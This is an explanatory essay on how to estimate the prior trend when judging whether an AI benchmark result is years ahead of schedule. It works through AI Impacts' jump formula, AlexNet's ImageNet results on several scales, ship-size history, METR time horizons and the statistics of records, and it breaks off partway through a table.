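# Estimating the prior trend from short and sparse AI benchmark histories

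## What does it mean to say that an AI result was years ahead of its trend?

Researchers follow progress in artificial intelligence mostly through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed test, such as a set of photographs to label or programming problems to solve, that they give to successive AI systems so they can compare results from different dates. A result better than every earlier one on the same benchmark is a record, or the state of the art. Records rise over time at some rate, which can be measured in percentage points a year. When a new system scores well above this trend, people often describe the gap in units of time. They say that the result came four years early or, as in the title of an analysis of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

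A claim that an AI result was years ahead of its trend depends on the prior trend, which is the rate and shape of progress estimated only from earlier results. Many benchmarks provide little data for that estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best systems score too close to full marks for the test to distinguish between them.

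Two other kinds of measure last longer. One is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long human experts need for each task, fits an S-shaped curve to the model's chance of success as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. This measure has a ceiling too. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were "getting harder to measure".

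The other is the capability index, a single score per model inferred from many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's relative difficulty from the models tested on more than one, and models that do well on harder benchmarks score higher. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.

### Why people measure jumps

Much of the interest comes from an old disagreement about whether AI will improve smoothly or in sudden leaps. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI development, looked for an answer in the history of other technologies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). If large leaps are common there, they should be less surprising in AI. The group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) explains why it cares about the question. A leap on the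 way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability in all domains, could give one party a decisive strategic advantage or make a single deployment matter enormously. AI Impacts saw no convincing argument that AI was especially prone to large leaps, but regarded the question as open.

By 2026, company policy also used the prior rate of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its own models. Anthropic meets the threshold when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from the period before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that AI's automation of that research is a plausible cause. According to Cotra's summary of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October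 2026* (2026), capabilities as measured by the AECI advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. Cotra concludes that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside readers have to rely heavily on the AECI. The policy compares two rates rather than measuring a single jump, but it still requires an estimate of the earlier rate, and a low estimate makes the threshold easier to reach.

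### AI Impacts' procedure

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the most explicit procedure for measuring a jump and describes the group's practice as of December 2019. The group developed the procedure for technology in general, including bridges, ships and explosives, and applied it to two AI trends.

A researcher first decides which results to judge. AI Impacts excludes any result with fewer than two predecessors, because a single earlier point has no slope. It also excludes results whose value is too ambiguous and results that probably have undiscovered predecessors, though it may still use them to establish the trend for later results. Finding a missing predecessor of middling quality would split one large jump into two smaller ones. For example, two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each came out more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts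 warns that both figures could easily reflect ignorance of other early machines.

When a trend's history is missing, a researcher can sometimes use a related series to limit how steep the trend could have been. AI Impacts had no long series for the world's largest ships when it assessed the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, but it did have one for the Royal Navy's largest warships. The world's largest ship is always at least as large as the largest naval ship, and the two were about the same size shortly before the *Great Eastern*. The world series must therefore have risen no more steeply than the naval one. Measured against the naval rate, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of trend, which is, if anything, an underestimate.

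The next step is to choose a shape for the trend. AI Impacts assumes a trend is linear (growing by the same amount each year) or exponential (growing by the same percentage each year) unless it is very clearly something else. If a trend does not curve upward, AI Impacts tends to call it linear, and in ambiguous cases it leans toward exponential.

The researcher then estimates the rate of progress, using a cruder method than a statistician might expect. They pick a window, the span of earlier results from which to estimate the prior trend, and divide the progress between its first and last points by the years between them, rather than fitting a line to all the points. In a window of eight records, the middle six don't affect the rate. They only help the researcher decide on the shape of the trend and where the window should begin. AI Impacts justifies this by saying that the judgement has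 already gone into choosing the window. If someone has picked a stretch over which progress was reasonably steady, its average is a reasonable guide to the next year. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the two end points, and on the researcher's choice of the first one.

The last step converts the new gain into years at that rate and takes away the years that actually passed. In symbols, the jump size J is

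J = [f(new) − f(last)] / r − elapsed years

where "new" is the result under judgement, "last" is the result before it, and the elapsed years are those between the two. For a linear trend f leaves the number as it is. For an exponential trend f is the logarithm, which turns equal percentage gains into equal steps. The rate uses the same f:

r = [f(last) − f(first)] / years from first to last

AI Impacts gives an example with a linear trend. The last result, five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but it took five. The jump size is therefore 95 years, which is the time from today until the old trend would have reached 800.

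Nuclear weapons are an example of the exponential version. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that chemical explosives went from about half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its strength over roughly a thousand years, which is a quadrupling per thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, or 2,250 times as strong as the earlier best. An increase of 2,250 times is a little over five and a half quadruplings, so these round numbers give a jump of about 5,600 years. AI Impacts puts it at about 7,000. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, because it cancels when one divides by r. The formula also works for error rates, where progress means a falling number, because the gain and the rate are both negative and their ratio is positive.

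When reading claims about AI, it is easy to forget to subtract the time that passed from the amount of progress. Eight months of progress in two months is a jump to six months ahead of trend, since two of the eight were expected anyway. AI Impacts at one point described a 2007 step in computer chess ratings as a bit over five years of progress at previous rates, while Grace later wrote of a point four years ahead of trend in 2008. If these are the same step, subtracting a year would explain most of the difference.

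Because AI Impacts' measure subtracts the elapsed time, it also does not count overdue progress as a jump. If a record stands still for a hundred years and then rises all at once by exactly as much as it would have at the old rate, J is zero. People at the time might well call the rise sudden, but J measures only how far a result is ahead of the old trend, and this rise just returns the record to it.

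### Ten years, a hundred years, and "robust"

AI Impacts calls a jump of more than ten years a discontinuity, and one of more than a hundred a large discontinuity. These thresholds are sensible for ships and bridges, whose records go back centuries, but very demanding for an AI benchmark. Suppose the record on a test marked out of 100 rose from 20 to 40 in two years, or 10 points a year. A perfect score one year later would add 60 points, which is six years of progress, and so would be five years early. No result on that test could therefore count as a discontinuity against a linear trend.

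AI Impacts treats a jump that passes the ten-year mark as important only if it also clearly departs from an established trend, which makes it a "robust" discontinuity. Many results beat the best-guess trend without being surprising, because the earlier data left the trend very uncertain. A researcher, Grace, therefore judged each discontinuity separately. She explains that a departure means less when the trend is noisy, short, sparse or inconsistent, and that the more ambiguous the trend, the larger the jump has to be. For example, the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, followed seven thousand years in which the tallest structures had grown from five metres to thirteen, and Grace counts it as robust. The next record, the Meidum Pyramid, was also a large discontinuity by the formula, but Grace did not count it as robust because after Djoser it was hard to say what the trend was.

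This is a judgement by eye, with no calculated margin of error behind it. It is still a real safeguard, as the results show.

### What the 2020 investigation found

Grace gives the number of trends as 37 at the start of the 2020 write-up and 38 at the end, which matches the project's main page. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, among them the *Great Eastern*, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons. Five more produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events put a trend at least ten years, and often at least a hundred, ahead of its best-guess course, but these trends were so unclear that Grace did not find this clearly remarkable.

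Of the 63 events that passed the ten-year test, 48 failed the robustness test. Applying the formula alone would have given roughly four times as many discontinuities as Grace considered robust. There is a further hint that poorly fitting trends generate jumps. Ten of the trends looked sometimes linear and sometimes exponential to the researchers as the data came in, and all ten contained a discontinuity. Trends that kept one shape throughout were about half as likely to contain a discontinuity.

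Grace also noticed that discontinuities tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in rate at some point, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a result far above the old trend may be the start of a faster one.

AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain a discontinuity, so its investigation does not give the odds of one in a technology picked at random. It found at least one large robust discontinuity in 32 percent of its trends, and it treats that figure as something like an upper bound. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a discontinuity of even ten years. The candidate in image recognition was AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Grace puts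 it only a few years ahead of what was "also a very short trend".

### Dividing by a rate

The main difficulty with applying the method to AI is that the jump size is a gain divided by a rate, so the estimate is very uncertain when the rate is small or poorly known.

In the extreme case, there was no progress at all before the result. AI Impacts gives the example of the number of scooters of a particular brand in the world, which went from zero to a positive number on the first day of production. By the formula, this was infinitely many years of progress in one step. AI Impacts sets such cases aside as a separate phenomenon, which is reasonable for scooters, but a new and difficult benchmark can look much the same in its first months. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that a really bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0 percent. Models may be improving a good deal while the measured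 rate stays close to zero, so the first system to score above 0 percent will appear to be an enormous number of years early.

Even where the data are much better, how early a result appears depends heavily on the choice of rate. Epoch AI found that the highest scores on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. For non-reasoning models the figure was 6 points a year. A new model that beat the record by 7 points, two months after the last record was set, would be four months early at 14 points a year and a year early at 6.

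A young benchmark provides less data than that. Suppose its record was 20 percent, then 30 percent a year later, and a new system scores 60 percent a year after that. The prior trend is 10 points a year, so the new result is two years ahead of it. If the first system had scored 24 percent, a difference of four answers on a 100-question test, the trend would be 6 points a year and the result would be four years ahead. If it had scored 16 percent, the result would be just over one year ahead.

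## How much does the jump depend on a linear or an exponential trend?

AlexNet is a good worked example because its benchmark had only two earlier winning results. It won the 2012 round of ImageNet's annual contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels for each photograph, and the organisers counted an error if none was right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists winning error rates of 28.2 percent in 2010, 25.8 percent in 2011 and 16.4 percent for AlexNet in 2012.

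The raw error rate fell by 2.4 points between the first two contests and by 9.4 points in the following year. At the earlier rate, a 9.4-point drop would have taken 3.9 years. It took one year, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of trend.

Suppose instead that error falls by the same proportion each year. The 2011 winner cut it by 8.5 percent, and AlexNet cut it by a further 36 percent the next year. At 8.5 percent a year, a 36 percent cut would take 5.1 years, so the jump is 4.1 years. A third option is to assume a linear trend in the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the average number of photographs per mistake. It rose from 3.55 to 3.88 and then to 6.10. The second gain is 6.7 times the first, so the jump is 5.7 years. With a linear trend in log-odds, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, the jump is 3.7 years.

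| Scale on which progress is assumed steady | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Change, 2010–11 | Change, 2011–12 | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of accuracy | 4.274 | 4.307 | 4.426 | 0.033 | 0.119 | 2.6 |
| Error rate (percent) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | −2.4 | −9.4 | 2.9 |
| Log-odds of a correct answer | 0.935 | 1.056 | 1.629 | 0.122 | 0.572 | 3.7 |
| Logarithm of error rate | 3.339 | 3.250 | 2.797 | −0.089 | −0.453 | 4.1 |
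| Reciprocal of error rate | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 |

The top row of the table shows that an "exponential" trend through the same results can mean two different things. If accuracy grows by a constant percentage each year, AlexNet was 2.6 years ahead of the trend, which is less than with a linear trend. If error shrinks by a constant percentage each year, it was 4.1 years ahead. A linear trend gives the same answer whether it is fitted to accuracy or error, because the two add up to 100%.

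Two earlier results aren't enough to tell which curve is right. Two points determine a straight line on any scale, so all five curves pass exactly through 2010 and 2011. A third earlier result might have shown that some of them don't fit, but the contest only began in 2010. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports jumps of 3, 4 and 6 years for raw error, log error and reciprocal error, and calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

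Many scales are possible besides these five. If a researcher may use any scale that keeps the results in the right order, the second step can be any positive multiple of the first, and the jump can be any number above minus one year. For example, the reciprocal of the cube of the error rate gives 11.4 years, which would make AlexNet a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. This is an odd choice for error rates, but AI Impacts uses the same transformation for ships.

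Any reason for preferring one curve must therefore come from outside the data. AI Impacts doubts that raw error would fall in a straight line, because it expects going from 50 to 49 percent wrong to be easier than going from 2 to 1 percent, though both are one-point steps. This seems right, and it counts against the 2.9-year figure, but it doesn't decide between the logarithm and the reciprocal. Halving a 2 percent error rate counts as much as halving a 50 percent one on the log scale, but 25 times as much on the reciprocal scale, because it adds 50 photographs per mistake instead of two.

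In later contests, the winning error was 11.7 percent in 2013, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 6.7 percent for 2014, 3.57 for 2015 and 2.25 for 2017. No scale makes these results a straight line, but the logarithm comes closest. Its fastest annual rate is less than three times its slowest, compared with more than five times for the reciprocal and more than seven for raw error. These results are weak evidence about the earlier trend because they came after AlexNet and mostly from systems like it. Still, about four years looks like the best single figure.

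Even that figure depends on treating the three contests as one test. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, partly to remove ones like "New Zealand beach", and swapped 90 more for dog breeds in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the results comparable because the size of the task stayed the same. But if the 2011 categories were slightly easier, so that the 2010 winner's error rate on them would have been 27.2 percent instead of 28.2, the earlier rate of improvement would be 1.4 points a year. The jump on raw error would then be 5.7 years, as large as the unadjusted jump on the reciprocal scale. AlexNet's team also submitted a version trained on extra images, which had an error rate of 15.3 percent. Using that result with the actual 2010 error rate raises the jump to 3.4 years on raw error and 7.1 on the reciprocal scale.

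### Ceilings and guessing floors

A percentage score is bounded, and the scales differ most near the bounds. At 2.4 points a year, error would have taken 10.75 years to fall from 25.8 percent to zero. Even a perfect score in 2012 would have been only 9.75 years early, so no result that year could have been a ten-year discontinuity on raw error. An error rate of 9.7 percent would have been one on log error, as would 13.3 percent on the reciprocal scale. AlexNet's failure to reach ten years is therefore informative only on the log and reciprocal scales.

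The logarithm, the reciprocal and log-odds all stretch without limit as error approaches zero, which creates the opposite problem. Real tests contain mistakes, so a program that recognised everything correctly would still lose marks. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 ImageNet test photographs by hand, they found five with wrong labels, or about 0.3 percent. Near that level, the trend on a log scale flattens out even if the systems keep improving. The log scale also magnifies small differences, because a fall in error from 0.6 to 0.5 percent looks as large as a fall from 30 to 25 percent.

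Near the bottom of the scale, random guessing can distort the trend. It hardly matters on ImageNet, where a program that picks five of the 1,000 categories at random is wrong 99.5 percent of the time. But on a multiple-choice test with four options, random answers score 25 percent. Suppose the records on such a test were 28, 31 and 52 percent in three successive years. On a log-odds scale, the last result is 5.1 years ahead of trend. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing and rescaling the remainder to run from 0 to 100 gives scores of 4, 8 and 36 percent, and the jump shrinks to 1.5 years. Most of the apparent jump came from treating the rise from 28 to 31 percent as a small improvement, although it doubled the score above chance. The correction is less reliable just above the guessing floor, where a single lucky answer can change the measured rate of progress a good deal.

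Unlike the other curved scales, log-odds treats success and failure symmetrically, so analysts don't have to choose whether to model accuracy or error as exponential. This makes it a reasonable default for scores between 0 and 100 percent, after correcting for guessing. But nothing about image recognition requires progress to be steady in log-odds.

### When the curve itself accelerates

AlexNet's jump varies by a factor of about two across these scales. The factor can be far larger for a series that accelerates. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* examines the *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858. The ship measured 22,990 tons by the builders' formula of the time, which estimated cargo capacity from a ship's length and width. The Royal Navy's largest ship of the line, the *Duke of Wellington* of 1852, measured 3,759 tons. The *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend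 by the builders' formula and 407 years ahead by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. It was 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend.

A hyperbola of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date. In AI Impacts' version, one divided by the cube of tonnage falls linearly and reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted tonnage becomes infinite. Because the trend predicts ships of every size by then, a ship from 1858 could be at most about 11 years early.

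Two ships from the naval series show the effect. The largest first-rate measured 2,530 tons in 1804 and 3,759 tons in 1852. A straight line through those two points rises by about 26 tons a year and puts the *Great Eastern* 745 years ahead of trend. An exponential grows by 0.8 percent a year and puts it about 210 years ahead. (The 416-year figure implies a slower rate, a little over 0.4 percent.) A hyperbola of AI Impacts' form puts it 15 years ahead. All three curves pass exactly through both points, yet the largest estimate is about fifty times the smallest.

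AI Impacts checked whether naval ships were a fair stand-in by comparing the largest warships with the RMS *Persia*, the world's largest ship when it launched three years before the *Great Eastern*. The *Persia* was only slightly bigger. However, the upper limit that the naval series puts on the earlier growth rate depends on the assumed curve. If naval ships were growing hyperbolically, the same comparison allows a jump of about 11 years.

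Unlike the ImageNet series, the naval series covers more than two centuries, which is long enough to give some evidence about the trend's shape. When the trend is treated as linear or exponential, as is usual, tonnage has eleven discontinuities of at least ten years and displacement has six. Neither has any when the trend is treated as hyperbolic. This is some evidence for the hyperbola, but weaker than it looks, because a jump can't be many years ahead of a curve that is close to its asymptote. AI Impacts knows of no reason why ship size should grow hyperbolically, and the curve wrongly predicts infinite ship size in 1869.

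Nobody built a longer ship until 1899, or one of greater gross tonnage until 1901. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, which measures ships by length, also puts the jump at about 40 years. As forecasts of when the rest of the industry would catch up, the exponential figure was ten times too long and the hyperbolic figure was far too short.

### One series, opposite forecasts

Something similar happened in 2026 with METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so the fitted trend is exponential, doubling about every seven months in its original data. It also fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that accelerates and then slows towards a ceiling, and found that the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, lay far in the future.

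*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) also fitted a sigmoid and put its inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. The fit used 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. A sigmoid far below its ceiling is almost exactly an exponential, so the early models fit both curves about equally well, and the evidence for a slowdown comes from the last few points.

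It also depends on how one measures the fit. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR minimised it in the horizon's logarithm. Suppose a curve misses a 200-minute horizon by 10 percent and GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes by 50 percent. In raw minutes, the misses are 20 and two, so the first counts a hundred times as much after squaring. On a logarithmic scale, the second counts more. Fitting on raw minutes therefore makes the curve depend almost entirely on the 2025 models. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because METR designed its method to minimise a different quantity. They also tested their curves only on the data they had used to fit them.

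Their stated aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer the curve as a firm forecast, and they regard continued exponential growth as plausible. They also propose a second model, in which total capability is the product of one sigmoid for the base model and another for its reasoning. In this model, the second inflection falls in June 2026, and the forecast diverges from METR's only after about July 2026.

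Later measurements contradict the single sigmoid. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection, which this curve placed in June 2025, so it implied that horizons would never exceed twice their level that month. *How to game the METR plot* puts frontier horizons in 2025 at between one and four hours, so the ceiling could hardly have been above eight hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which still allowed for that ceiling. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

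METR changed its tasks during this time, so the measurements aren't perfectly consistent. But when METR (2026) spliced its January task suite onto the older estimates, the long-run doubling time was still 196 days. A change of tasks is unlikely to explain a result five times the supposed ceiling. The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast diverged from METR's only a few months ago, but there is no sign yet of the plateau.

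The old exponential trend also predicted poorly, because it grew too slowly. Cotra notes that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January she raised her own forecast to 24 hours, with only about a one in five chance of exceeding 40 hours, roughly a working week.

Progress faster than an exponential was also consistent with the data. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's results and finds that they describe the past equally well. If the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly, the horizon reaches 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033. If the logarithm follows a quadratic, the range is mid-2028 to early 2032. A judgement made today about whether the next model is early would also depend on which curve is assumed.

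### Does capability have a natural scale?

One can object that looking for the right curve is misguided because AI capability has no natural scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measuring the size of an advance requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Benchmark scores can rank systems but can't show how far apart they are. If one pupil gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but we can't conclude that she is 50 percent better.

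According to Lewis, capability indexes have the same problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index converts scores into capability with an S-shaped function, which makes a rise from 50 to 88 percent on a benchmark count for twice as much as one from 27 to 50. Other functions would fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Time horizons do have real units, but Lewis finds that their logarithm rises almost linearly with the plain percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes, so the same results look linear as scores and exponential as hours. If hours measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, at 719, would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

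If Lewis is right, AlexNet still beat its predecessors, but the claim that it was four years ahead of them depends on a convention. Defenders of such claims have several answers.

Even if the choice of scale is a convention, some scales predict better than others. A comment on *How to game the METR plot* defends exponential growth in time horizons by pointing to a six-year trend and to similar trends in other datasets. A scale is useful if straight lines on it keep predicting the next result, whether or not the scale is natural. So far, straight lines on the logarithm of the horizon have predicted better than the June 2025 sigmoid. This is a good reason to choose a scale when the history is long enough to test its predictions. Two earlier results are too few, because both are needed to fit the line and neither is left to test it.

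METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models, and estimated this relationship from the data instead. They found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and their version better predicted results held back from the fit. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and both count as 23 months of progress at one doubling every seven months. A model that crossed the flat stretch in a single release would look well ahead of trend without being much better. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially over time.

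The choice of scale matters less when different scales roughly agree, as they do for AlexNet. Every scale in the table gives between 2.6 and 5.7 years, so "a few years, and less than ten" is a safer estimate than "four". Agreement between separate measures of AI progress is harder to interpret. Epoch's index and METR's horizons both sped up in 2024, but Lewis suggests that both may reflect a shift towards tests that suit reasoning models.

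Measures closer to real work agree less well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons measured on internal work at OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from models' scores on Epoch's index. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If these gaps were constant, they would not affect a jump measured in years, because multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the growth rate unchanged. METR (2026) notes that horizons on visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software, which doesn't matter here for the same reason. A difference in growth would matter, and Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If so, the same model could be early on one measure and late on the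 other.

A year is the same length on every scale, so measuring a jump in years avoids the choice between a linear and an exponential trend when one can watch the old trend catch up. The *Great Eastern* launched in 1858 and a longer ship appeared in 1899, and that gap is 41 years whether one plots length, its logarithm or its cube. AI Impacts' jump size, however, depends on when the old trend would have reached the new level, and that date has to be estimated by extending a curve. Nobody will ever observe when the methods before AlexNet would have reached its 16.4 percent, because by the 2013 contest the vast majority of entrants had switched to deep convolutional networks like AlexNet.

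## Should the trend be drawn through records only or through every result?

The jumps calculated for AlexNet so far, 2.9 years on raw error and 4.1 on its logarithm, use only the winner of each year's contest. Russakovsky and colleagues list the best error rate of each of the 21 teams that entered from 2010 to 2012. A trend through the winners shows how fast the best result improved, while a trend through all the teams shows how fast the typical entrant improved. These rates can differ a great deal. For example, if weak teams copy a leader who has stopped improving, the typical result improves quickly while the record stays the same.

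Records seem the natural choice because people who call a result years ahead of its trend usually mean that it beat all earlier results. But a record depends on how many people tried and how lucky they were, as well as on how good their methods were.

### How records behave when nothing improves

People go on setting records for a while even without any progress. Glick (1978), in *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, explains why, using a series of independent attempts that are all equally good. The first is automatically a record. The second has a one in two chance of beating it. The third has a one in three chance of being the best so far, because any of the three is equally likely to be the best. In general, the kth attempt sets a record with probability 1/k, so n attempts produce on average

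1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

records. For 65 attempts this comes to 4.76. Glick compared it with 65 years of weather data for each month in Vancouver, which contained an average of 4.17 record highs for rain and 4.25 for sunshine.

The sum grows very slowly, reaching about 7.5 records after a thousand attempts and 14.4 after a million. But chance records are common in a short benchmark history. Eight equally good systems would produce 2.7 records on average, and three results in a row will rise by luck alone one time in six. A large number of records is much better evidence of progress. Glick puts the chance of ten or more record highs among 100 random results below 5 percent, and notes that British athletes broke records far more often than Oxford's rainfall did.

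Contests with more entrants also tend to have better winners. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a formula from which one can work out how far the best of n scores should lie above the mean, in standard deviations:

E(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a score falls below x. We raise Φ(x) to the power n − 1 because all the other scores must be lower, and multiply by n because any of the scores could be the best. The result is about 1.2 for 5 scores, 1.5 for 10 and 2.2 for 50.

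Suppose entrants on a test average 50 points each year, with a standard deviation of 5, and that 5 teams enter in the first year, 10 in the second and 50 in the third. On average, the winners would score 55.8, 57.7 and 61.2. The third winner would be 0.9 years ahead of the trend set by the first two, even though nobody's methods had improved.

If the number of attempts keeps growing by a constant percentage, new records continue to be set. When attempts double every year, each year's attempts make up about half of all attempts so far, so there is about an even chance that one of them sets a new record. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) traces this result to a 1975 model of the growing number of athletes, and *Records in a changing world* also finds that the rate of new records settles at a constant level.

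The effect shrinks once a field is large. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams at ImageNet in 2013 and 36 in 2014, while the winning error rate fell from 11.7 to 6.7 percent. On the bell-curve assumption, going from 24 to 36 teams improves the expected winner by 0.17 standard deviations. The 2013 error rates had a standard deviation of about 5 points, leaving out one very poor entry, so the extra teams would account for less than one point of the five-point drop.

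Records also partly reflect luck. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) describes the winner of a public challenge as "good combined with luck", because the best score among many systems tends to overestimate the ability of the system that got it. If 1,000 programs answer 100 yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, the best of them will get about 66 right. With only ten such programs, the best would get almost 58. ImageNet's tests were too large for this to matter much. Russakovsky and colleagues put AlexNet's error rate between 16.0 and 16.8 percent with 99.9 percent confidence.

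If the new result was lucky, the jump comes out too large. If the result just before the new one was lucky, the prior rate is too high and the new gain too small, so the jump comes out too small. If every record was lucky by a similar amount, the effects cancel out.

### Years without a record

A list of records leaves out the years in which nobody set one. Suppose the record on a test was 40 in 2022 and 50 in 2023, stayed at 50 for two more years, and reached 70 in 2026. The list of records gives a prior trend of 10 points a year. By AI Impacts' formula, the 20-point gain in 2026 was then two years of progress in three years, so the result was a year late. Listing the standing record for every year instead gives a prior trend of 10 points in the three years to 2025, or 3.3 a year. The 2026 gain would then be six years of progress in one, and the result would be five years early.

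The first calculation treats the flat years as a delay, and the second treats them as evidence that progress had slowed. Which is better depends partly on whether anyone was trying to beat the record. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) points out that a record may stand still because the technology has stalled, because researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or because scores have reached its ceiling. Results below the record can help distinguish these cases by showing whether many teams tried and failed to beat it or nobody was using the benchmark.

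Flat stretches are common. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 record curves by shape, each of which had at least five entries over at least a year. Of these, 241 most resembled stagnation followed by a burst. In this pattern, a low prior rate can greatly inflate the jump.

### The cost of counting everything

Using every result adds data for each date but doesn't make the history longer. For example, the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests provide 15 team results but only two dates. Only 51 percent of the 3,765 benchmarks that Ott and colleagues examined had results from three or more dates, the minimum for AI Impacts' method, and fewer still will have had three records.

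Many of the extra results also come from entrants who were not close to the frontier, or not trying to reach it. One ImageNet team in 2014 had an error rate of 99.5 percent, the same as random guessing would give. In 2012, the LEAR-XRCE team entered to see how well a simple method performed. The method assigns each photograph to the category whose average image is most similar to it. The team's four submissions had error rates between 34 and 41 percent.

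Mixing small, cheap models with large ones causes the equivalent problem for current AI models. Suppose a developer's flagship scores 60 one year, and the next year the developer releases a successor that scores 70 and a small model that scores 50. The average score stays at 60, so a trend through every release would show no progress, even though the best model improved by 10 points and customers gained a cheaper option.

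Repeated submissions give some teams extra weight. ImageNet's presentation of the 2010 results counts 35 submissions from 11 teams. The three best in its list all come from the winning team, NEC, and have error rates between 28.2 and 28.3 percent, so a "top three" drawn from that list would count one system three times. The list also gives the last-placed team an error rate of 98.8 percent, while Russakovsky and colleagues give 78.7. Choosing one figure over the other changes the 2010 average across teams by almost two points but does not change the median, the middle team's result.

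There are several compromises between using the records alone and using everything. The mean of the top three teams depends less on one lucky score than the record does, though it still improves when more teams enter. An upper quantile, such as the score that the best quarter of entrants reach, doesn't improve just because the field grows, but it does improve when weak entrants leave. Keeping one model per developer removes duplicates and cheap versions, but gives a careless newcomer as much weight as the leader. One can also follow the same developers over time, so that the mix stays fixed. (Epoch AI has tested its own index with the data prepared in four ways, and METR has compared one developer's trend with the trend for all.)

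### AlexNet with every team counted

The table applies these options to ImageNet, using the team results reported by Russakovsky and colleagues. Every row uses the same gain for AlexNet, which lowered the record error from 25.8 to 16.4 percent. Only the prior rate differs between rows.

| Prior trend drawn through | Error in 2010 (percent) | Error in 2011 (percent) | Fall (points) | Jump on raw error (years) | Jump on log error (years) |
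|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 28.2 | 25.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
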